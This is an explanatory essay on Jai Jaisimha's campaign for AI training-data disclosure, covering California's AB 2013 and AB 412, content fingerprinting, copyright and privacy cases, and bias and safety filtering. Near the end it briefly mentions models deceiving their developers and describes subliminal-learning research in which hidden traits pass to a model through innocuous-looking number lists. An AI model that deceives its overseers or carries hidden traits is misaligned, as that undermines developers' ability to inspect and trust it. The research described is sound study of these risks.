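# Jai Jaisimha's case for training-data transparency as the foundation of AI accountability

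## Who Jaisimha is and what he wants developers to disclose

Jai Jaisimha is a Seattle engineer and entrepreneur who argues that companies building artificial intelligence should have to publish what data they train it on. In October 2023 he and Rob Eleveld, a former technology chief executive, founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that presses for AI transparency laws, mainly in US states. The coalition helped pass AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to post a summary of their training data. Jaisimha sees such disclosure as the basis for enforcing copyright, protecting privacy, checking for bias and making AI systems safer.

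Training data is the material a model learns from. JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, defines it in its *Brief* on the same policy question as "computer-readable information" for teaching models to find patterns, make predictions or generate content. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, this is mostly text. Software breaks the text into short pieces, and the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct piece slightly more likely. Over many predictions, the parameters come to reflect grammar, facts and style. Developers usually refine the model on further data, such as conversations that people wrote or rated. The finished model is a very large file of numbers from which nobody can read a list of sources, so outsiders have to ask the developer what went in or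 infer it from the model's output.

Jaisimha took his first AI class in the late 1980s, he said in From Startup to Exit's *Gen AI Series*, a June 2024 podcast interview with him and Eleveld. He finished a doctorate at the University of Washington in 1996, working on statistical pattern recognition. *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024) describes his internship in those years at a start-up doing research for government agencies, where he learned the importance of curating data and validating models. At Microsoft, AOL and RealNetworks he worked on delivering music and video online while respecting copyright and users' privacy. He also worked at Amazon, founded the advertising-technology company Appnique, and was chief technology officer of Hitch Works, which ServiceNow bought in 2022. The University of Washington made him an affiliate professor in September 2023.

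The coalition began a month later. GeekWire reported that it grew out of a conversation on a camping trip to Whidbey Island, and that Eleveld and his wife provided its first funding. It now has two legal arms, one for research and education and one for lobbying. Jaisimha told Gillam that states can often act faster than the federal government. He said on the podcast that California also appealed to him because its legislators have several experienced staff, while most in Washington state have one. Eleveld reasoned that states copy one another's laws, and that a patchwork of state laws makes even the industry want a federal standard.

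Tech Policy Press lists Jaisimha as a contributor, but he has made his case mainly in testimony and interviews. The Transparency Coalition also publishes a good deal without a byline, and some of it goes further than he does. Its *Input Safeguards* calls training-data transparency "the foundation of ethical AI", while Jaisimha said on the podcast that training data was at the root of many, but not all, of the harms people worry about.

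### The argument

His reasoning starts from how developers gather data. He told GeekWire that he had become concerned about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices". He explained on From Startup to Exit that most commercial developers treat anything publicly available as theirs to use, including personal details that someone else posted without permission. He also listed audio from YouTube videos, books from collections that researchers had assembled, and newspaper articles from behind paywalls.

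From there he argues that a model's output depends on its training data. Gillam reports his view that indiscriminate collection makes models prone to hallucinations, meaning confident but false or distorted output, and that transparent, curated data makes them less so. This is the most contestable step in his argument, partly because a developer can curate data in private or publish a list of poor sources. A model trained to produce plausible text can also state a falsehood even if all its sources were accurate.

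The next step in the argument is that outsiders cannot see the inputs, which was hard to dispute in 2024. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, cites OpenAI's refusal to share details of how it built the dataset for GPT-4. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

Jaisimha concludes that nobody can hold developers to account without disclosure, but his own examples suggest that some accountability was possible when people had the money or skill to investigate. He said on the podcast that most of what the public knew about training data came from researchers who found the content or copyright owners who proved that a developer had taken theirs.

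Jaisimha wants to make developers name their sources and explain how they got the data and under what licence. His phrase for this is "empty your pockets". One of the podcast's hosts asked whether it was too late, since the big models already existed. Jaisimha replied that developers train every improved model from scratch, so they can deal with the data afresh each time. That is true of wholly new models but less so of updates made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller body of data.

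Jaisimha made the best-known version of his argument on 25 June 2024, before the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Witnesses that morning had two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes him as saying that "we as citizens know more what goes into this pack of gum" than about AI models. In the same testimony, he rejected the objection that training data is a trade secret.

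The gum comparison is Jaisimha's. Eleveld prefers a nutrition label on a cereal box, and the coalition's unsigned pages speak of "ingredients lists". An ingredients list names what is in the packet, while a nutrition label gives amounts. Either can be vague. American gum wrappers typically list "gum base", which can cover many substances, and "web text" could be just as vague on an AI label. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses evidence from nutrition labels to show how hard disclosure rules are to enforce. The comparison with food labels works well as a complaint about secrecy, but as a design for a law it leaves open how specific the label must be and who checks it.

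### What AB 2013 requires

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill in January 2024. Eleveld testified for it before an Assembly committee, and Jaisimha before a Senate committee, which approved it 10–1. Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk* reports that both founders suggested changes to strengthen and clarify the bill. The final votes were 38–0 in the Senate and 75–0 in the Assembly, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024.

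California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering at least twelve items:

1. The datasets' sources or owners.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. How many data points they contain, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable.
4. What types of data points these are: the kinds of label, or general characteristics if there are no labels.
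5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers without individual identities.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.
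10. The period of collection, with a notice if collection continues.
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether development involved synthetic data generation, the making of artificial data that statistically resembles real data.

Half of these items begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with little more than yes or no. Some of those answers are predictable. The answer to item 5 is yes for any large collection of web text, because most modern writing is copyrighted automatically, so an author learns almost nothing from that answer.

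The first item matters most for Jaisimha's purposes, and its wording is the loosest. The act does not define "high-level summary", as the law firm Goodwin points out in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic described categories of data without identifying specific datasets.

The act otherwise applies broadly. It covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, and it applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as well as to the original maker. Its definition of training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty and does not specify an enforcement agency.

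Jaisimha testified for a broader bill than the one Newsom signed. The June version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, covered all AI systems. It required sample values from the datasets, a description of any cleaning, and the dates of first and last use. Lawmakers later dropped the sample values and last-use dates, and limited the act to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill partly because AI systems help decide whom to hire, but the act does not cover a system that only scores job applicants and generates no content.

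### The Data Declaration

Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* provides a template with sixteen fields. The coalition wants business customers to demand a completed declaration whether or not a government requires one. It likens the declaration to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the risks of a company's software or services.

Suppose a developer licenses the archive of Saltbox Kitchen, an invented cooking forum. Its declaration might look like this:

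| Field | Possible values | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Text | Saltbox Kitchen forum archive |
| Owner | Text | Saltbox Media |
| Description | Text | Members' recipes, questions and replies |
| Size | Number | 41 million posts |
| Category | Web text, images, music, video, books | Web text |
| Licence type | Commercial, proprietary, public domain, fair use claim | Commercial |
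| Licence name | For example GPL, Apache, Creative Commons | Private agreement with owner |
| Collection period | Start and end dates | March 2009 to December 2024 |
| Usage period | Start and end dates | February 2025 to present |
| Contains personal information | Yes or no | Yes |
| Opt-in obtained for personal information | Yes or no | No |
| Licence mechanism for personal information | EULA (end-user licence agreement), terms of service, privacy policy, click-through | Terms of service |
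| Personal information anonymized before training | Yes or no | Yes |
| Contains copyrighted information | Yes or no | Yes |
| Licence governing copyrighted information | Fair use, commercial licence | Commercial licence |
| Synthetic training data | Yes or no | No |

A forum member who found this entry would learn that a developer had trained on the archive, that nobody had asked the members, and that the developer was relying on terms the members accepted when they joined. Under AB 2013, the same developer might cover the archive with one sentence about licensed web text, some of it containing personal information. The biggest difference is that the template has a separate entry for each dataset. It also requires more information than the act about consent, anonymization, the type of licence and the legal basis for using copyrighted work.

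The Data Declaration has gaps of its own. "Anonymized: yes" could mean that the developer removed usernames but left in the towns and illnesses that members mentioned. The form lists "fair use" as a licence, although it is a legal defence for using a work without one, so a developer that scraped books without permission could still complete the form truthfully. The form also has no field for cleaning or filtering, which AB 2013 does cover. This omission is odd because the campaign's co-founder blames uncurated data for bad outputs. The form mostly records where data came from and the developer's right to use it, so a reader would learn little about the data's quality.

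### Three levels of openness

Suppose a member of the Saltbox Kitchen forum once pasted in a chapter from someone's cookbook. The declaration would not help the cookbook's author, who has no reason to look up a forum she has never visited. She needs to know whether her book is in the training data. A researcher studying what the model learned about food allergies would need to search the posts themselves.

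People debating transparency often conflate dataset summaries, answers to queries and access. A summary describes a collection in general terms, an answer to a query settles whether one work or one person's data is present, and access lets somebody examine the data directly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, makes finer distinctions in its *Policy Questions Blog 1*, which separates written documentation from statistical measurements, interactive visualizations and direct access.

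Jaisimha has clearly asked for summaries. He also said on From Startup to Exit that disclosure would let people "verify their data is included" or ask for its removal. A summary alone would not let most people do that, and AB 2013 creates no right to query a developer. A separate California bill, AB 412, would create one for copyright owners. Neither AB 2013 nor the Data Declaration includes public access to the data. The founders' proposals, as GeekWire listed them, included an audit mechanism to verify what developers had used, and Eleveld has described audits by third parties. Auditors would presumably need to see at least some of the data, so audits would give a few people access under controlled conditions.

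In the same list, Jaisimha also calls for the use of personal data and copyrighted work to be opt-in. At the June 2024 legislative hearing, he declared "strong support" for AB 2877, a bill to require consent before developers trained AI on children's personal data, according to the CalMatters transcript. An opt-in rule would limit collection, whereas a developer could meet every disclosure requirement in AB 2013 without asking anyone's permission. Opt-in would probably also change the models more than disclosure would. GeekWire noted that having to disclose data and get consent would likely push developers towards smaller, more focused datasets. Jaisimha would welcome that, having "always been a fan of applying AI to constrained problems".

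## How disclosure is meant to help copyright owners and protect privacy

On 18 March 2025 Jaisimha testified to a California Assembly committee in favour of AB 412, a bill that would have let copyright owners ask developers whether their works were in the training data. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, presented it as the next step after AB 2013. She said an owner who had learned from a summary that a dataset contained copyrighted material would still want to know, "is it mine?"

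CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, prints Jaisimha's testimony under Bauer-Kahan's name and attributes some later answers, apparently his, to an "Unidentified Speaker". Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* (2025) quotes sentences that are not in the transcript and may come from a prepared text.

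In the transcript, Jaisimha starts with C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages that Google assembled, and Books3, a dataset containing the text of nearly 200,000 pirated books. He credited the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research organisation, with finding "ample evidence of copyrighted information" in both. The coalition's version mentions the institute only in connection with C4, which is probably more accurate. The best-known work on Books3 was by the journalist Alex Reisner, and in 2023 The Atlantic turned it into a tool for searching by author. Outsiders could study both datasets because copies were publicly available, so the findings reveal little about the data developers keep private.

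Jaisimha said news organisations had found that models could reproduce whole articles, including some from behind paywalls. The unidentified speaker added that a request for an Italian plumber with a big moustache had produced Nintendo's Mario. Jaisimha also cited a chatbot voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson, though that example is weaker because OpenAI said it had hired a different actor.

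Jaisimha told the committee that developers should have purged the copyrighted works from their training data, but had instead played "whack a mole or hide the evidence" by blocking prompts and outputs that exposed the copying. He argued that the model still benefits from the works, while owners lose their best means of detecting their use. He is right that outsiders can learn less about a filtered model's training, though filters also stop some infringing copies from reaching users, which owners presumably want.

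Jaisimha also accused developers of "data laundering", by which he meant signing well-publicized licences with a few large companies while claiming that they may use everyone else's work for free. These deals make the whole supply of data look cleaner than it is. The phrase more often refers to companies using datasets that universities or nonprofits collected for research. The deals also show that developers will pay owners who have enough bargaining power, and most of the artists at the hearing had very little.

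### Matching a work without handing it over

Jaisimha wrote his doctorate on using fingerprints to match pieces of content, and he spent part of his three minutes explaining that AB 412 was technically feasible. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing, sets out the procedure that Bauer-Kahan had just added to the bill:

1. The developer publishes enough information for owners to compute compatible fingerprints.
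2. The owner computes a fingerprint of her work and sends it with proof of identity and the work's copyright registration number.
3. The developer compares it with fingerprints of its own data.
4. The developer lists any of her works that it finds, or tells her that there are none.

The owner never sends the work itself. She might reasonably hesitate to give a developer a clean copy of something she does not want it to train on.

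An ordinary hash would miss copies that had been even slightly altered. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and the standard ones produce a completely different code if anything in the file changes. With the widely used SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a developer had stripped the page numbers from a book, the code for that copy would differ from the code for the author's, and the developer could truthfully report no match.

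AB 412 therefore relied on approximate fingerprints, which stay similar when the files are similar. Suppose the cookbook author takes a passage of 104 words, which contains 100 overlapping sequences of five words (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). Somebody pasted the passage into the Saltbox Kitchen forum and changed four words, well spaced out. Each change alters five sequences, so the two versions still share 80. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 different sequences, so their overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67.

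A developer with billions of pages cannot compare every sequence in every pair of passages. A technique called MinHash estimates the overlap from a much smaller sample. It runs all the sequences in a passage through a hash function and keeps only the lowest value. Each of the 120 sequences is equally likely to produce the lowest value, and the two passages will have the same lowest value only if that sequence is one of the 80 they share, so the chance of a match is also 0.67. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each passage a fingerprint of 128 numbers. About 85 of these should match for the two passages, compared with almost none for unrelated passages, though the count for the two would usually fall between 75 and 96 because of random variation.

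Somebody has to decide how many agreements count as a match. A low threshold catches heavily edited copies but produces more false matches, and a high one does the reverse. Both sides would also have to fingerprint their texts in short pieces. If the author had fingerprinted her whole 80,000-word book as a single item, the forum passage would overlap with it by only about 80 in 80,000. The expected number of agreements would then be about 0.13 out of 128, and the search would miss the passage.

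Jaisimha testified that developers already use nearly the same fingerprinting technique to remove duplicates from their data. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who advised on the amendments, wrote to the committee that researchers had known of the method since 1993 and that a developer could compute the fingerprints in one pass through the data. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), Bauer-Kahan later described a live demonstration in which a nonprofit searched public training datasets for images of legislators and got instant answers. The demonstration is good evidence that the search works on data somebody has already collected and indexed, but weaker evidence that it would work on a private dataset that a developer has processed many times.

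### What the opponents said

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued at the March 2025 hearing that developers could not comply because the US copyright database is "more like a card catalog than an actual database". Bauer-Kahan accepted the criticism of the records and said the amended bill asked owners to supply the fingerprint for that reason. The unidentified speaker overstated the change by saying that developers would not have to catalogue everything. The amended text still required "reasonable efforts" to identify and document copyrighted works, so EFF's objection applied to that part of the bill for another year.

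EFF also said that large companies could afford the lawyers and licences while start-ups could not. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill applied only to developers of models, not to firms that build products on someone else's model, and that anyone able to train a large language model could run the search. This answered the objection for most app makers, but the definition of a developer still covered anyone who "substantially modifies" a model, which could include a small team fine-tuning an open one.

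The group's third objection was that matching systems make mistakes. It cited YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with owners' files and often blocks lawful uses. Nobody answered this directly, though Bauer-Kahan said repeatedly that her bill would not stop anyone from using anything. A false match under AB 412 would have led to a mistaken notice and perhaps a lawyer's letter, which is less serious than a blocked video. At the Senate hearing in June 2026, Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that any fingerprint meant to be both unique to a work and tolerant of changes will produce some errors. He was right about the trade-off, but Zhao had already said that developers can adjust it.

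The hardest objection to answer came from Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, who said that developers do not train on everything they collect, and that they reformat and clean the data before training. A match with the original collection might therefore not prove that the model was trained on the work, and a search of the processed data might miss a work that was used. According to the coalition, Jaisimha replied that keeping track of content and its origins is "rudimentary data engineering practice". A developer could answer an owner accurately if it had fingerprinted files when it collected them and recorded which ones remained after each stage of cleaning, but it would struggle without those records, especially for older models.

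### What became of AB 412

The committee approved the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. Legislators then put off further votes until 2026, as Mullin (2025) reported for EFF that July in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*.

Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill considerably when it came back. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412* (2026) records her agreement to remove the duty to document copyrighted works and much of the technical detail, leaving owners with a right to ask questions that developers had to answer. The last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), gave developers 30 days to search their datasets and other records for exact or substantially similar copies. Fingerprints became one acceptable search method among others. Owners could sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses,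 whichever was greater, with each late day counting as a new violation, but only after giving the developer 30 days to correct the violation.

Even as written, the right covered only works on file with the US Copyright Office, apart from some old sound recordings. It would therefore have helped the cookbook author if she had registered her book, but probably not the forum members. It also did not apply to models trained only on public datasets, which owners could in principle search themselves.

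Even after these changes, BSA (2026), a software trade association, wrote that the bill threatened "massive statutory liability" for failing to meet demands that were often impossible. The Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved it 12–0 in June, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 13 August. The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) lists it as held, without giving a reason. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that the legislative session has since closed, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

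### What an owner gains by knowing

A developer's confirmation that it had trained on a work would have helped the owner prove copying. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) explains that an owner cannot win a copyright case just by showing that two works look alike, because the second artist may have created hers independently. The owner needs either direct evidence of copying or both proof that the other side had access to the work and substantial evidence of copying. An illustrator with a small following who sees a suspiciously familiar AI image can usually get that proof only by suing, which few illustrators can afford. An answer that the work was not used could also spare both sides a hopeless case.

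EFF (2026) disputed the need for this disclosure. It counted more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the US and said that uncertainty about training data had not been a meaningful barrier to bringing them. But that count leaves out any owners who couldn't sue because they didn't know whether their work had been used.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, the best-known of these cases, gives some support to both sides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had acknowledged training on the Pile, an open collection of text that included Books3, and a group of authors relied on that disclosure when they sued in 2024. The lawsuit itself then revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and had later bought and scanned millions of printed ones.

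The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use and that scanning the purchased copies was lawful, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering nearly 500,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. In May 2026, the judge delayed approval of the settlement and asked for more information about its terms, including the lawyers' request for $320 million.

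The ruling complicates the case for AB 412. The authors' successful claim depended on where Anthropic got the books, but AB 412 would have let them learn only that their books were in the training data. Jaisimha's broader demand, that developers disclose how they obtained their data and under what licence, comes closer to covering what they needed to know. The case also supports the Chamber's point that developers do not train on everything they collect, since Anthropic kept some books without using them for training. But the pirated copies were unlawful whether or not a model was trained on them, so a search limited to the final training data could have missed some of them.

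Disclosure would have helped even less in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later. The plaintiffs already knew that Meta had copied their books, and Meta did not dispute it. They lost on fair use because they had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would harm the market for theirs, and a list of training data could not have supplied that evidence.

In *Copyright and AI training data—transparency to the rescue?* (2025), the legal scholar Adam Buick argues that transparency helps copyright owners enforce whatever rights the law already gives them, so its value depends on those rights. His main example is the European Union, where owners can opt out of having their works mined for data. If the opt-out works badly for individual authors, a better description of the training data will not fix it. Buick considers transparency necessary but insufficient. This seems right, and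 it limits Jaisimha's claim, because a developer could answer every query honestly and still owe the owner nothing.

Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) calls the bill unnecessary however the courts rule. It argues that owners have nothing to enforce if training is fair use, and can already sue if it is infringement. The second point is weak, because owners cannot sue over uses they do not know about. Brookings concedes that owners would still need a way to find out, but would leave that to the federal government.

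### Personal data

Jaisimha wants developers to get opt-in consent for using personal data. Disclosure would help to enforce this, because a regulator cannot check for consent without knowing whose data a developer used. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose little more than whether their training data includes personal information, which any large collection of web pages will.

That answer is of little use to an individual, because it does not tell her whether the developer has her address or medical history, or where the data came from. California's privacy law lets residents ask many companies what they hold about them, but it excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only data collected from the person herself. These limits matter a great deal when a developer scraped the data from other people's websites. The answer may be more useful to regulators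 or journalists, who can at least ask the developer to explain it.

Leigh Wickell, a privacy attorney who advises the coalition, identifies another obstacle in its 2024 paper, *Privacy Harms in the AI Age*. She argues that American courts often reject privacy claims unless the person can show a concrete harm. Her clearest example is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a credit agency that had wrongly labelled people as potential terrorists. The Court allowed only those whose reports had gone to outside companies to sue. Somebody whose details are in a training dataset but have never appeared in a model's output looks more like the people whose reports stayed in the agency's files, so she might not be able to sue even if she could prove her data was there.

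Wickell wants full descriptions of training data, stronger enforcement of existing laws, and direct access to the data for regulators. She also wants legislators to let people sue over a violation without proving harm. State legislatures could do that for their own courts, but the Constitution requires proof of harm in federal court, and the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that Congress cannot simply remove that requirement. Her proposal for regulators is therefore more promising, since a regulator does not have to show that it was personally harmed.

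The coalition has proposed two tools for individuals. A Training Data Verification Request would let people ask whether a developer had used particular material, and a Training Data Deletion Request would let them ask for its removal. AB 412 would have created a version of the verification request for copyright owners.

Checking whether training data includes a person's details is harder than checking for a fixed text such as a book, because the details may be scattered over hundreds of pages, under a name she shares with thousands of others. To search properly, the developer might need her to supply more personal information than it already had. Hashing also protects a phone number less well than a novel, because a computer can hash every possible phone number until one matches, while nobody can reconstruct a novel from its hash.

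Deleting one person's data from a trained model is difficult because every piece of training data adjusts the same parameters, so no part of the model corresponds to that person's record. Bauer-Kahan told the March 2025 hearing that she had left deletion out of AB 412 because a developer would have to discard the model and retrain it. The Senate privacy committee's analysis cites an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost $63 million. Researchers are developing cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust an existing model, but it is difficult to prove that they remove the information. A developer can also filter the model's output, a practice Jaisimha criticizes in copyright cases.

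Removing a record from the dataset is much easier and would keep it out of the next model trained from scratch. That fits Jaisimha's argument that developers can deal with their data afresh each time. But removal would not affect models already in use or copies of the dataset that other people have downloaded. It also might not stop false statements. Wickell describes a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who said that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong and that OpenAI had not met his request to delete and correct it. If the model was guessing, the training data may not have contained a wrong date to delete.

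An audit of CommonPool, an open dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, shows that people can learn much more from the data than from a description of it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1% of the dataset and found images of passports, credit cards and birth certificates, along with résumés that they could connect to real people. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but it had missed many of them. A summary could have truthfully reported the personal information and the blurring without revealing the missed faces. The researchers found them because they could look at the images, but anyone else who downloaded the dataset could see the images too. Giving access only to regulators or approved auditors, as Wickell and the coalition's founders have suggested, would avoid republishing people's passports.

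## Whether disclosure makes AI systems fairer and safer

Jaisimha also expects disclosure to improve the models. He argues that developers who never have to reveal their data collect it carelessly, which leads to biased, false or harmful output. In his view, having to publish their sources would push them to select and clean their data, which would make their models safer and more useful.

Jaisimha mainly uses "safety" to mean protection from unreliable or abusive products. On *From Startup to Exit*, he said that hallucinations and deepfakes (convincing imitations of real people) had first worried him, and complained that companies were rushing AI to market. He told Gillam that models had even been trained on child sexual abuse material. The Transparency Coalition's unsigned pages give more attention to bias. In *Input Safeguards*, the coalition claims that whether a system's output is fair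 "depends entirely" on its training data. Safety researchers usually also worry about other risks, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon or deceiving its own developers.

### Why disclosure might lead to curation

Explaining the third step on the podcast, Eleveld said that a developer that had to disclose its use of personal information would think harder about keeping that information, because it might be sued. If the developer also had to license its data, he said, the cost would make it buy less and choose more carefully. Ekata, the fraud-detection company he used to run, spent $11 million on data licences in a year when its revenue was about $67 million.

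A developer that considers its training fair use can publish its sources without paying for them, so disclosure alone would not create a licensing cost. Fear of lawsuits would lead developers to remove the material most likely to get them sued, which may not be the material that makes a model unreliable. Removing newspapers and published books, for example, would reduce the legal risk but leave anonymous forum posts as a larger share of the training data.

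LAION-5B, an open dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images, provides better evidence for this step. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. The nonprofit that compiled the dataset took it offline and published a cleaned version the next year. Outside scrutiny thus led the nonprofit to remove material that Jaisimha specifically worries about. But as with CommonPool, the discovery depended on access to the dataset itself.

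Curation can also introduce bias. When Google made C4, it discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Researchers at the Allen Institute and elsewhere also needed access to the data to discover, in 2021, that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

Careful curation would not end false answers either. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, attributes their persistence to next-word prediction itself. Training data has little to do with Jaisimha's complaint on the podcast that a model will answer the same question differently each time. The software usually picks each word partly at random, and a developer can reduce the variation by changing a setting.

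### What an auditor could learn about bias

Neither AB 2013 nor the Data Declaration has a field for the demographic or linguistic make-up of a dataset. A developer could include this information under a more general heading, but doesn't have to. Google's 2025 model document, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as training data. It mentions "various programming languages" but no human languages, and gives no proportions. The lack of a dedicated field is a serious gap in a campaign that traces unfairness to training data, especially as fuller templates exist. Hugging Face counts demographic information among the "essential characteristics" that good dataset documentation describes.

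The Open Markets Institute, which supports AB 2013, argues that basic disclosures can help identify bias. If an auditor suspects that a chatbot favours some groups when employers ask it to assess CVs, a summary of its training data might help her decide where to look. If the developer had named the websites that supplied most of the text, she could read them and see whom they ignored or disparaged. With the data itself, she could count how often the text connects women's names with nursing or men's with engineering. She still would not know how the chatbot treats applicants, because later training might have corrected the pattern or made it worse.

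She could find that out by testing the chatbot, without access to the data. She might submit 4,000 CVs, giving a randomly chosen half names common in one group and the other half names common in another. If the chatbot recommended interviews for 52% of the first half and 46% of the second, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a six-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But she would not know what had caused the gap, or which other biases to test for.

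Eleveld's account of Ekata shows how testing and data can work together. When Ekata's fraud scores were wrong in Southeast Asia or Europe, it was because its training data there was worse than in the US, so it worked with customers in those regions to improve the data. Ekata's own staff did this using data they already had, so the account supports keeping good records more than it supports publishing them.

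ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), a think-tank report mainly about privacy, recommends that policymakers focus on outputs rather than training inputs. Outputs are the better place to start for detecting bias. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face gave the best argument for also looking at inputs when he briefed a federal advisory committee in February 2024. According to NAIAC's *Proceedings* (2024), he said that methods for evaluating models were not yet mature enough to guarantee trustworthy results. In his opening statement, he added that data contamination makes even good tests less reliable. Contamination means that the test questions were in the training data, so a model may score well by remembering the answers. Ruling it out requires searching the data itself for the questions, which can't be done with only a summary.

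### Filtering, hidden traits and tracing

Curating training data can clearly make a model safer in at least one respect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from the training data would leave a model lastingly ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For some of the models, they first filtered the data with a program that flagged any document containing at least two terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons, which was about 8% of documents. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, while a milder one used a small AI classifier to identify and keep harmless documents from the last part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

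The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on tests of the subject, scoring no better than chance on one type of test, but did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried withstood further training combined with such prompts.

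These results support Jaisimha's last step, but for a narrower range of harms than he has in mind. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text sometimes made other researchers' models easier to trick into harmful responses. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Safety filtering also removes different documents than a licence check would. An openly licensed virology paper, for example, would pass every legal check in the Data Declaration.

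A public summary would not have been enough to judge how well harmful content was filtered from the training data. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether it cleaned its data and why, and "filtered for safety" would probably meet that requirement. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they evaluated the result. Publishing everything would also carry a risk, and O'Brien's team withheld its dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

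Sometimes even the full training data would not reveal a problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell one model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out replies that contain anything but numbers, then train a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes picks cats, although its new training data never mentioned them.

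Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In a version of the experiment with wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with an add-on of one size. It was only 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They could not check whether these findings also explain the effect in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found it reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

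A summary of this data could truthfully describe it as synthetic lists of numbers, and an auditor who read every list would learn no more. Knowing which model produced the numbers and what instructions it followed would be more useful, but neither AB 2013 nor the Data Declaration specifically requires that information. Because the effect is so fragile, it is only weak evidence that hidden traits spread through ordinary training, though it is better evidence that inspecting data has limits.

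Eleveld, not Jaisimha, told GeekWire that with narrower models "you can trace the outputs" to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim with a tool that does something similar for a general model. The tool looks for passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in its training data. The Allen Institute publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, which for the largest comes to 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

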